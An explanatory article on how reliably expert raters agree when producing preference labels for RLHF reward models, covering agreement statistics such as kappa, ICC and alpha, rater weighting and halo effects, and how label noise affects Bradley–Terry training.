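# When expert preference labels are too unreliable to train reward models

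## How expert ratings become training data, and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their answers. Raters compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions guide the first model's further training. When the questions are medical, psychiatric or legal, developers often hire professionals as raters, relying on an expert's judgment being right and on another expert judging in much the same way. The second assumption concerns inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters judge the same items alike, beyond what chance or the spread of scores would produce.

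A common view is that experts agree about factual errors but disagree about overall quality. Testing this requires care because "agreement" can refer to several statistics, and the same ratings can score well on one and poorly on another.

### From the rating screen to the trained model

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. A physician sees the question (the prompt) and two answers. Both state the correct maximum dose, but answer A adds a warning about liver disease, while answer B is friendlier. The physician chooses A. This produces a preference label, which records that a rater judged one answer better than another, but not why.

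The label joins thousands of others in a dataset for fitting a reward model, a model that scores answers and whose scores guide the training of another model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all from one person at one sitting. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model's scores r to make this quantity small:

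loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A gap of 1 between two scores therefore predicts that raters will choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 0 predicts an even split. If the model scores A one point above B and the physician chose A, the loss is 0.31. If a colleague chose B, the loss on that label is 1.31, and training on it pulls the scores together. With both labels in the data, the total loss for this pair is lowest when the gap is zero. The formula doesn't include who the rater was or how sure they felt.

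In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The physician's choice therefore affects answers that no physician has read. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this step, none of them with human labels.

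Researchers sometimes choose to discard information from ratings. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers let raters indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

### Forms of feedback

In a pairwise preference, a rater chooses between two answers. The choice is quick to make and is usually a global judgment of each answer as a whole, but it doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which a rater always values one type of answer at 1. The rater values another type at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, when they overlook its merits. Pairwise labels favour the first type, although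 the second averages at least 4.

A scale rating gives each answer a number, such as the 1–7 score for overall quality that Ouyang and colleagues also collected. It shows how much better one answer is than another, but raters must decide what a 5 means. According to *Open Problems*, rating on a scale takes more effort than comparing answers and leaves more room for inconsistency between raters. The usual remedy is to provide anchors, which are descriptions or examples that define points on the scale. A scale can also cover a single quality. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers scored coverage, accuracy and coherence separately from overall quality.

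To mark an error, the rater highlights a passage and says what is wrong with it, for instance a dose ten times too high. This method depends on the rater noticing the error. *Open Problems* cites work by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

A yes/no criterion is a fixed question about the answer, such as whether it "states the maximum daily dose". A structured judgment is a verdict built from the answers to such questions, and a rubric is a written set of criteria or scale descriptions. Ouyang and colleagues used eleven yes/no items but trained their reward model only on the rankings. They replaced an earlier item on whether an answer was "potentially harmful" with narrower ones, because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

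The form of the feedback affects the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of annotators judged the same 119 examples in two ways. They agreed at a rate of 0.84 on whether an answer was acceptable and 0.72 on which of two answers was better. These rates can't be compared fairly, because the pairwise task allowed ties, with half a point when only one annotator chose a tie, and because two people who accept most answers will often agree by chance.

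### What the early papers reported

The papers that established RLHF for language models gave agreement as a plain percentage.

| Work | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who supplied the training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| | Labelers hired separately, without a screening test | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
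| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |

The InstructGPT figure of "about 73%" is thus the agreement rate among the labelers who supplied its training data. The labelers who skipped the screening test agreed with each other slightly more often. The gap between the 77% and the 63% is probably due in part to how the labelers were managed. The summarization team trained its labelers to agree with the researchers and monitored them throughout. Anthropic let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful, did not filter them by agreement, and called the agreement rate poor. Short summaries are also easier to compare than open-ended conversations.

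In later papers, agreement varies with what raters are asked to judge. In *HREF* (2024), human agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task categories. Student annotators for *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86% when judging harmlessness.

Many studies report no agreement statistic. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a count by Amidei and colleagues, who found agreement statistics in 18% of 135 papers on generated text. In *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), the share was 34% of 173 papers. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found 46% among 284 papers on long generated texts, and 51% among those that reported more than one annotator. The three samples differ, so the rise may not be a real trend. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study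 of three psychiatrists, complain that major RLHF publications rarely report reliability. The early papers in the table did report agreement, but as raw percentages, which don't account for agreement by chance.

### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Suppose two physicians sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe. Both choose "safe" for 40, both choose "unsafe" for 40, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. Their agreement is 80%. But each of them chose "safe" half the time, and two people guessing at that rate would match on 50% of the answers. Cohen's kappa removes this chance level:

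kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means worse than chance. When raters choose between two answers, with no ties, and pick the first and second equally often, chance agreement is 50%. Under those assumptions, the InstructGPT labelers' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% to 0.26.

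Now give the physicians 100 answers from a better model, nearly all of them safe.

| | Mixed answers | Mostly safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "safe" | 40 | 89 |
| Both choose "unsafe" | 40 | 1 |
| They split, half each way | 20 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Agreement has risen, but kappa has fallen sharply. Each physician now chooses "safe" 94% of the time, so they would agree 89% of the time by chance. The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the labels. Of the eleven answers that either physician flagged as unsafe, both flagged only one, so the labels are a weak signal for finding unsafe answers despite the 90% agreement. However, kappa alone cannot show whether the raters are poor or the sample contained too few unsafe answers to test them. The full table of counts gives more information than either agreement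 or kappa.

At the extreme, kappa stops existing. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators agreed on every one of 120 answers about whether the diagnosis was right, but all the answers fell into one category. Chance agreement was then also 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero. The number of categories matters too. When Mei and colleagues tested their own coders, yes/no questions gave 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, while questions with several options gave 69% and 0.52. (A sample write-up later in the same paper has different figures, 73% and 0.54 for the yes/no questions.)

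Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates everything, and Krippendorff's alpha where some ratings are missing. Alpha compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected if the same ratings fell on the items at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

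On a numerical scale, disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between two scores, so a 2 and a 5 count as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. Suppose two raters give four answers the scores 4 and 5, 2 and 2, 3 and 4, and 1 and 1. The average squared difference is 0.5 between scores for the same answer and 4.43 across all pairs of the eight scores, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/4.43, or 0.89. If instead one rater gives every answer a 4 and the other gives every answer a 2, the averages are 4 and 2.29, and alpha is −0.75. Two raters who are each consistent but hold different standards can therefore produce a negative alpha.

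### Where the differences come from

To explain that last example, we need to divide disagreement more finely. Suppose three physicians score two answers out of 5. Dr Adams gives them 5 and 3, and Dr Baker gives them 4 and 2. They differ only in rater severity, a constant tendency to score higher or lower than others. Dr Chen gives them 2 and 4. Chen prefers the second answer, so adjusting for severity won't remove the disagreement. This is called rater-by-item interaction. A month later, Adams scores the same two answers again and gives both a 4, which is inconsistent with the first scores. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (*Noise*, 2021) call differences in severity "level noise", stable rater-by-item interaction "pattern noise", and inconsistency within one person "occasion noise".

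Adding the real differences between the answers gives four components:

total variance = items + severity + interaction + occasion

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. If item variance is 1 and the other components are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the ICC for a single rater is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. This version, ICC(2,1), counts differences in rater severity as error. That is appropriate for scale ratings if different raters score different answers, because a strict rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 4 may then mean the same thing. Severity doesn't affect pairwise preferences from one rater. Adams and Baker produce the same preference label, and only Chen prefers the other answer.

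Averaging several raters' scores reduces the error. The mean of three such raters has an ICC of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Studies that report only the ICC for the mean of k raters, written ICC(2,k), can make individual raters seem to agree more than they do. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored answers about diabetic kidney disease. The same empathy scores gave an ICC of 0.552 for a single rater and 0.860 for the mean of all five. The lower figure applies to a developer who buys one label per answer. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that most panels had five members or fewer.

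Separating interaction from occasion noise requires the same people to rate the same answers twice, and few studies do this. Jafari and colleagues collected one rating per psychiatrist and answer, so their data cannot separate the two. Occasion noise may also be systematic, in which case averaging would not remove it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was skewed in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically.

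### Why an ICC does not travel, and what the cut-offs are worth

The ICC also depends on which answers the researchers picked. With the same raters, whose total error variance is 1, the ICC is 0.50 if the answers vary widely in quality (an item variance of 1), but 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20 if they are more alike (an item variance of 0.25). The raters' typical error is one scale point in both cases. A study that mixes answers from weak and strong models will therefore tend to report higher reliability than one that uses only strong models, and it is risky to rank professions or rubrics by ICCs from different sets of answers. Reliability can also fall over time as models improve and their answers become more alike. Anthropic's researchers similarly found that their reward models predicted human choices less accurately when both answers scored highly, and they gave the closeness of such answers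 as one reason.

Researchers usually read these statistics against fixed cut-offs. Cicchetti's guidelines, as Jafari and colleagues apply them, class an ICC below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.59 as fair, 0.60 to 0.74 as good, and 0.75 or more as excellent. For Krippendorff's alpha, 0.80 is good and anything under 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, and neither set comes from an analysis of reward models. In the example above, the same raters move from "fair" to "poor" when someone swaps the answers. Cicchetti wrote for standardized psychological tests, which may be used to make decisions about individuals. A reward model pools thousands of labels, so how much low reliability harms it depends on whether the errors cancel out or all go in the same direction.

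High agreement also does not establish validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

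## Why raters who agree on the parts can disagree on the whole

In the earlier example, Dr Chen preferred the answer that two colleagues had scored lower. Chen may have perceived the answers differently, for instance by missing an error, or may have perceived the same things but weighted them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models acting as judges, calls the first a difference in "perception" and the second a difference in "prioritization". The view that experts agree about errors but disagree about quality assumes that they mostly perceive the same things and prioritize them differently.

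### A global judgment as a weighted sum

A simple model treats a global judgment as a weighted sum of the attributes that a rater perceives:

global score = w₁ × attribute₁ + w₂ × attribute₂ + w₃ × attribute₃

Each weight w is how much that attribute matters to the rater, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two physicians score two answers out of 5 on each attribute and give the same scores.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Caution | Rater 1's total | Rater 2's total |
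|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Answer Y | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Rater 1's weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | | |
| Rater 2's weights | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |

Rater 1's total for X is 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.4. Rater 1 prefers X and Rater 2 prefers Y, although neither has misread anything. More careful reading would not make them agree, nor would correcting for how harshly each rater scores.

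X leads by one point on accuracy and one on caution but trails by three on warmth, so a rater prefers X whenever the weight on warmth is below 0.25. If X led on all three attributes, every rater with positive weights would choose it. Different weights can therefore reverse the preference only when each answer is better on at least one attribute, which is probably more common when neither answer has gross errors.

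Psychologists have used this kind of model since the 1950s. Egon Brunswik's lens model describes a judge who cannot observe something directly, such as the severity of a disease, and infers it from visible cues. One side of the lens represents the task and the other the judge (Brunswik Society, 2025). Each cue has a true relationship to severity and a weight in the judge's verdict. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how Hammond used the lens model to study clinical judgment, which led to a method called policy capturing. In this method, one person judges many cases in which the cues vary, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the verdicts.

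*Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reviews studies of how doctors judge "paper patients", written cases that give every doctor the same findings and so rule out disagreement about what a doctor observed. In one study, 56 rheumatologists looked at measurements for 50 such patients from before and after a year's treatment. They agreed poorly on which patients had improved to an important degree, with a kappa of 0.3. Some patients were significantly better according to some doctors and significantly worse according to others.

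Raters' inconsistency with themselves explains only part of this disagreement. Most doctors who judged duplicate cases gave similar scores both times, with correlations above 0.7. Seven who repeated the task a year later were almost as consistent across the year (0.70) as within one session (0.76). Differences in how raters weight the parts explain more. Two rheumatologists who shared the care of the same patients held similar beliefs about how they judged severity, but the weights fitted to their judgments were quite different. One relied heavily on the patient's own overall rating, which the other ignored.

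Doctors' stated weights also predicted their judgments poorly. Fitted weights explained 88% of the variance in rheumatologists' judgments of new cases, while the weights they stated explained 34%. Doctors who discuss their priorities can therefore seem to agree more than their judgments do. For two doctors diagnosing ear infections, the rules they stated would have given the same diagnosis in about 80% of cases, but the rules fitted to their actual diagnoses did so in 58%.

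Showing doctors their fitted weights may help them agree. Two clinicians choosing patients for a trial made judgments that correlated at 0.63. After an hour discussing individual cases, the correlation was 0.64, and after another hour with graphs of their weights, it was 0.76. The result is only suggestive because it comes from two people with no comparison group. A good fit doesn't prove that doctors add up weighted cues in their heads, and Kirwan and colleagues treat the regression as describing doctors who judge as if they did.

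### Weights in peer review and in ratings of AI text

Reviewers of scientific papers often give both part scores and a verdict. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, call differences in how reviewers convert the scores into a verdict a major source of inconsistency. The organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, tried to remove those differences by giving reviewers rules for converting scores on eight criteria, each rated from 1 to 6, into a recommendation. Many reviewers ignored the rules, under which a paper with a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1s earned a "strong accept", even if clarity was its only strength.

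Noothigattu and colleagues instead used the reviews to learn a single rule for converting criterion scores into an overall recommendation. They chose the rule whose recommendations had the smallest total distance from those the reviewers gave. Their only requirement was that a paper scoring at least as high as another on every criterion never receive a lower recommendation. If all reviewers read every paper and agree on the criterion scores, the method amounts to taking the median recommendation. On 9,197 reviews from another AI conference, 79.2% of the papers it selected had also been accepted, though nobody can say whether the rest were better than the papers they would have replaced.

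Weights matter for AI answers too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in AI text and another group score its overall quality. In a regression of the overall scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. So an error that everyone can see may barely affect the preference label.

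That regression pools all the raters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied differences between people, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 crowdworkers. Of the features measured, length had the largest average weight, at 0.23 on a standardized scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

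These differences were hard to measure for any individual. With a median of six conversations per person, the weights estimated from one half of someone's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with those from the other half. To estimate an expert's weights, a developer will need many more judgments from that expert, perhaps on the 50 or so cases that the doctors judged.

Participants' stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to text measures of those attributes, such as the density of names and numbers for factual content. But participants who said an attribute mattered did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Part of the gap between what raters say and what they reward may therefore come from how researchers measure the attributes.

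*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fitted a separate regression for each annotator and concluded that they often disagreed because they had different priorities. Some valued narrative clarity over emotional immediacy, and others the reverse. For six of the seven annotators, the quality that best matched their overall preference agreed with it at a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which random answers would not produce.

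*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) and similar studies show that raters also differ in how they use a scale, but one finding suggests they may not differ in how they weight the parts. *SpeechCritic* (2026) predicted raters' overall choices between speech samples from judgments of five qualities. A model that could weight each quality separately got 92.1% of the choices right, no better than an equal-weight sum. However, the choices were majority votes, which can cancel out individual differences in weights, and the benchmark excluded comparisons without a majority.

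### Other reasons to disagree about the whole

Raters usually have nothing to check a global judgment against. They can look up the maximum dose of paracetamol in a formulary, but no reference work ranks two answers by overall quality. When a check exists, it can show that experts' weights are wrong. Kirwan and colleagues describe a study of pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, in which X-ray imaging of the arteries established the diagnosis. Doctors gave the least weight to heart rate, which was the most informative cue. Without such a check, raters may keep different weights indefinitely, or agree on bad ones.

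Raters may also rank answers similarly but set different thresholds for each score. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of expert aesthetic judgments, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters agreed somewhat more when comparing pairs, with correlations to the group consensus of 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for scale ratings. But they still had different thresholds for calling a tie, with tie rates ranging from 0% to 25.7%.

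A rater's verdict can also depend on who they imagine reading the answer. When rating an answer about paracetamol, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another may picture a heavy drinker with liver damage. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts' average scores differed especially widely on whether an idea met a real need and how large its market was, both of which depend on assumptions about the users. Krippendorff's alpha for need was −0.23 in one field and 0.05 in another. Alpha for technical validity, which sounds more factual, was no better, at −0.03 and −0.28, so breaking a verdict into parts does not guarantee that raters will agree on the parts.

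Finally, the rater cannot see the consequences of an answer. Whether a missing warning does harm depends on what the user does next. Ouyang and colleagues replaced their item on "potentially harmful" answers because of this difficulty.

These problems don't usually arise when raters identify a factual error. A maximum dose ten times too high is wrong whoever reads it, and a physician can confirm that without deciding how much warmth matters. But two physicians who agree that the dose is wrong can still disagree about how dangerous the mistake is, because one expects the user to check the packet and the other does not.

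### Why a total can be more reliable than its parts

Averaging scores across criteria can counteract the fall in agreement from parts to whole suggested by the weighted-sum model. Suppose an answer's quality affects its scores on ten criteria equally and has a variance of 1 across answers. Each score also contains an independent error with a variance of 2. The reliability of one criterion is 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. When a rater's ten scores are averaged, the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to 0.2, so the reliability of the average is 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83. Two raters who often disagree about single criteria can therefore agree well on the average.

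This gain requires criteria that rise and fall together. If the ten criteria vary independently, averaging shrinks the real differences between answers as much as it shrinks the errors, and reliability stays at 0.33. The weights must also be fixed, because raters who choose their own will disagree on the total again, as in the worked example.

Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, tested whether raters at scientific conventions agreed more when they rated criteria separately. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. The criteria ratings had higher inter-rater reliability than the overall ratings in four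 of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment with posters, the criteria ratings were also more reliable, but the difference was not significant.

A rater may also do some of this averaging mentally. *VALUE Research Hub*, from the US college and university association AAC&U, describes a study in which experts and non-experts scored speeches. Inter-rater reliability was 0.23 for word choice and 0.41 for persuasion, but 0.65 for visual aids and 0.75 for vocal expression, which require less interpretation. Reliability for the global score was 0.63, well above the weakest parts. So whether experts agree more on the parts than on the whole depends on which parts the rubric contains.

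### The halo effect

Scores for the parts of an answer are less informative if they all come from one overall impression. In the halo effect, a rater's general opinion of something influences their ratings of its separate attributes. A physician who likes an answer's tone may also score its accuracy generously.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed raters some answers next to prompts the answers had not been written for. The mismatch should lower ratings for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because the instructions asked raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters nevertheless reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers. Their counts of repetition and refusals, which are easy to see, did not change.

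Tone had a similar effect. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write assertively, crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors that the researchers had found. When the models wrote hesitantly, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers' annotations were not fully independent, and professionals may resist a confident tone better than crowdworkers do, but a rating labelled "factuality" can still partly measure style.

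Halo limits the benefit of adding criteria. In the ten-criterion example, suppose each score has an error variance of 2, of which 0.5 comes from a rater's personal impression that affects all ten scores. Averaging cannot remove that portion, so the reliability of the average falls from 0.83 to 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.15) = 0.61, and adding more criteria cannot raise it above 0.67. If an assertive tone instead impresses every rater, agreement rises on every criterion while validity falls.

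Part scores can correlate highly without a halo effect, because good answers may be good in several ways. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, average perceptions of 21 models on seven attributes correlated at 0.92. After the researchers removed this common quality, participants still favoured models that others saw as strong on the attributes those participants had prioritized. So the part ratings contained some information specific to each attribute, though the result does not show how much of the correlation was due to halo.

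### Scoring the parts first

One remedy is to delay the overall judgment. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a way to do this for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Decision makers choose a handful of key attributes in advance. They score each one separately, using only the evidence that bears on it, and discuss the overall judgment only after all the scores are in. They can stop early if they find something disqualifying, such as fraud.

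The main evidence comes from hiring. In 1956, Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall interview ratings with separate scores for six traits. A simple average of the six predicted recruits' performance better than an intuitive verdict from an unstructured interview. An intuitive verdict given after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. This is evidence about validity, because the army could compare the ratings with later performance, but it does not show how closely two interviewers agreed. The article's evidence for the full protocol is one venture capital firm's experience, and it acknowledges that measurable effects "will take years to assess".

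The protocol also doesn't resolve raters' differing priorities. It advises against fixed weights because executives dislike them and criteria may interact. Delaying the verdict should weaken first impressions and make it harder to overlook an attribute, but the two physicians in the worked example would still choose opposite answers.

Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, tested scoring order on 257 school essays. Teachers who scored six traits before giving a global score averaged 3.00 on the global score, on a six-point scale. Those who gave the global score first averaged 2.77, close to the 2.79 from teachers who gave only a global score. Scoring the traits first also raised the trait scores, except for "conventions" (grammar, spelling and punctuation), which depends mostly on counting errors. Think-aloud recordings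 suggested that teachers who began with the traits looked for evidence of merit and gave borderline essays the benefit of the doubt.

Scoring the traits first did not improve agreement, which was 95% in either order. But that figure counts scores one point apart as agreement, so there was little room for improvement. Only six teachers scored the traits first, and the higher averages may partly reflect their leniency. Singer and LeMahieu recommend giving the global score first so that the trait scores don't influence it. Kahneman and colleagues recommend the opposite order because they want the parts to inform the overall judgment. The right order for rating AI answers depends on whether a developer thinks the global judgment contains something that the criteria don't cover.

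Raters can sometimes delay their overall judgment. *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process* (Gardiner, 2004) found that first impressions swayed people who scored single essays, but that people who scored portfolios averaged the quality of the separate pieces fairly accurately. An AI answer is more like a single essay, because the rater reads all of it before scoring any part.

A stronger measure is to give each rater one attribute to score across many cases. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) found in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* that this helped evaluators apply a consistent standard but reduced efficiency, with mixed effects on bias. They note that it suits tasks with separable parts, such as exam questions, better than peer review, where everyone must read the whole paper. Raters of AI answers also have to read the whole answer, even to score one attribute.

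### What to look for in the evidence

These explanations lead to different expectations, and several can hold for the same set of ratings.

| If disagreement comes mainly from | Ratings should show | Agreement should rise with |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights | High agreement on criteria and lower agreement on global judgments, especially when answers involve trade-offs | A total with fixed weights |
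| Different thresholds | Similar rankings but different scores | Anchors or pairwise comparison |
| Independent errors on each criterion | Low agreement on single criteria and higher agreement on totals | More criteria that measure related qualities |
| Personal halo | Strongly correlated part scores from each rater, with similar agreement on the parts and the whole | Separate raters for separate criteria, or narrow factual questions |

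Only differing weights produce the pattern described in the common view of expert disagreement. A study that collects part scores and global judgments from the same raters can test for differing weights by applying one rater's fitted weights to another's part scores. In the worked example, applying Rater 1's weights to Rater 2's part scores gives 4.4 for X and 3.8 for Y, which matches Rater 1's choice of X. If two raters' choices still differ after the swap, the raters probably perceived the answers differently.

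## How rater disagreement affects a reward model

Raters may disagree because they weigh criteria differently, use different thresholds or make mistakes, but in a preference dataset all three appear only as some labels favouring one answer and some the other. Some of this disagreement drops out of the calculation, and more labels can outweigh some of the rest. The remainder changes what the model learns however much data there is.

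### The Bradley–Terry model

The training loss given earlier comes from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

Taking log odds turns this into a subtraction: log[P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B). We can therefore calculate the gap between A and B from how each compares with a third answer. As Bramley (2007) explains in *Paired Comparison Methods*, this is why raters don't need to compare every answer with every other.

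Minimizing the loss finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If a share p of raters choose A and nothing else constrains the scores, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds the other response's by log[p / (1 − p)]. This gap is about 1 when 73% of raters choose A, and about 2.2 when 90% do.

The model therefore predicts some disagreement, even between raters who follow it exactly. When two responses' scores differ by 1, each rater picks the higher-scored one 73% of the time, so two raters agree only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. The model assumes that all raters choose according to the same set of scores, and that they become less predictable only when the scores are closer.

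### Severity cancels within a pair

Bramley's chapter, which is about comparing standards between exam boards, sets out an argument from Andrich (1978). Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is its quality, minus the rater's severity, plus a random error. The rater chooses whichever answer makes the better impression, so the choice depends on the difference:

impression of A − impression of B = (quality of A − quality of B) + (error on A − error on B)

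A severe rater thinks less of both answers by the same amount, so severity cancels out when the rater compares them. Rater-by-item interaction, such as a rater's particular liking for one of the answers, doesn't cancel out and can reverse the label.

A rater's severity cancels out only if the same rater judges both answers. If a strict physician scores A, a lenient one scores B, and the developer turns the two scores into a preference label, a one-point difference in severity can outweigh a half-point difference in quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Diverging Preferences*. They derived preferences from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 1–5 helpfulness ratings, by subtracting the scores that the same annotator gave to both answers.

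Raters must also share an idea of what is good. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays in pairs, which produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.97. They note that individual bias doesn't matter as long as judges use shared criteria, but that their model fails if judges disagree about what counts as good. The ranking pooled about 12 comparisons per essay, so a single judge's choice would be much less dependable.

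In a check Bramley describes, the fitted model predicts each choice, and a judge who often makes choices the model predicted were unlikely probably has a different conception of quality. A developer can run the same check on physicians, but only if the dataset records who supplied each label.

### Absolute agreement and consistency

Because severity cancels, the usual ICC can make ratings look worse for pairwise training than they are. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement and counts severity as error. ICC(3,1) measures consistency and leaves severity out:

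ICC(3,1) = items / (items + interaction + occasion)

In the earlier example, where ICC(2,1) was 0.50, ICC(3,1) is 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.63. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends reporting both when they differ, because a gap suggests systematic differences between raters.

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* reports an ICC(2,1) of 0.076 and an ICC(3,1) of 0.143 for ratings of factuality. Removing differences in rater severity nearly doubled the coefficient, but it remained very low, and both confidence intervals included zero. Differences in how harshly raters scored were therefore not the main problem with those ratings.

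Which coefficient to use depends on how the developer will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that picking out the highest- and lowest-rated photographs requires consistency, while selecting every face above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. By the same reasoning, ICC(2,1) suits a safety filter that blocks every answer rated below 3, or a reward model fitted directly to scores from different raters. Consistency is closer to what matters for pairwise training, but it is also an approximation because it depends on the size of the differences between scores, while a preference label records only their direction. If two raters have labelled the same pairs, it is better to measure their agreement on those pairs.

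### Random flips

The simplest kind of error is a random flip. Suppose two raters share a true preference, but each independently records the opposite with probability e. As *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) sets out for this standard model of noisy annotators, they disagree exactly when one of them flips and the other doesn't, which has a probability of 2e(1 − e). Their agreement A is therefore:

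A = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

2A − 1 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

When raters choose the first and second answers equally often, 2A − 1 is also Cohen's kappa.

If 100 labels have a flip rate e of 0.16, on average 84 are right and 16 are wrong. The wrong labels cancel 16 of the right ones, leaving a net signal of 68. Flips therefore shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e but leave the random scatter about the same. Because scatter in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, making up the loss takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This equals 1/(2A − 1), where A is the rate at which two raters with independent errors agree.

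| Agreement | Implied flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 0.11 | 1.7 times |
| 73% | 0.16 | 2.2 times |
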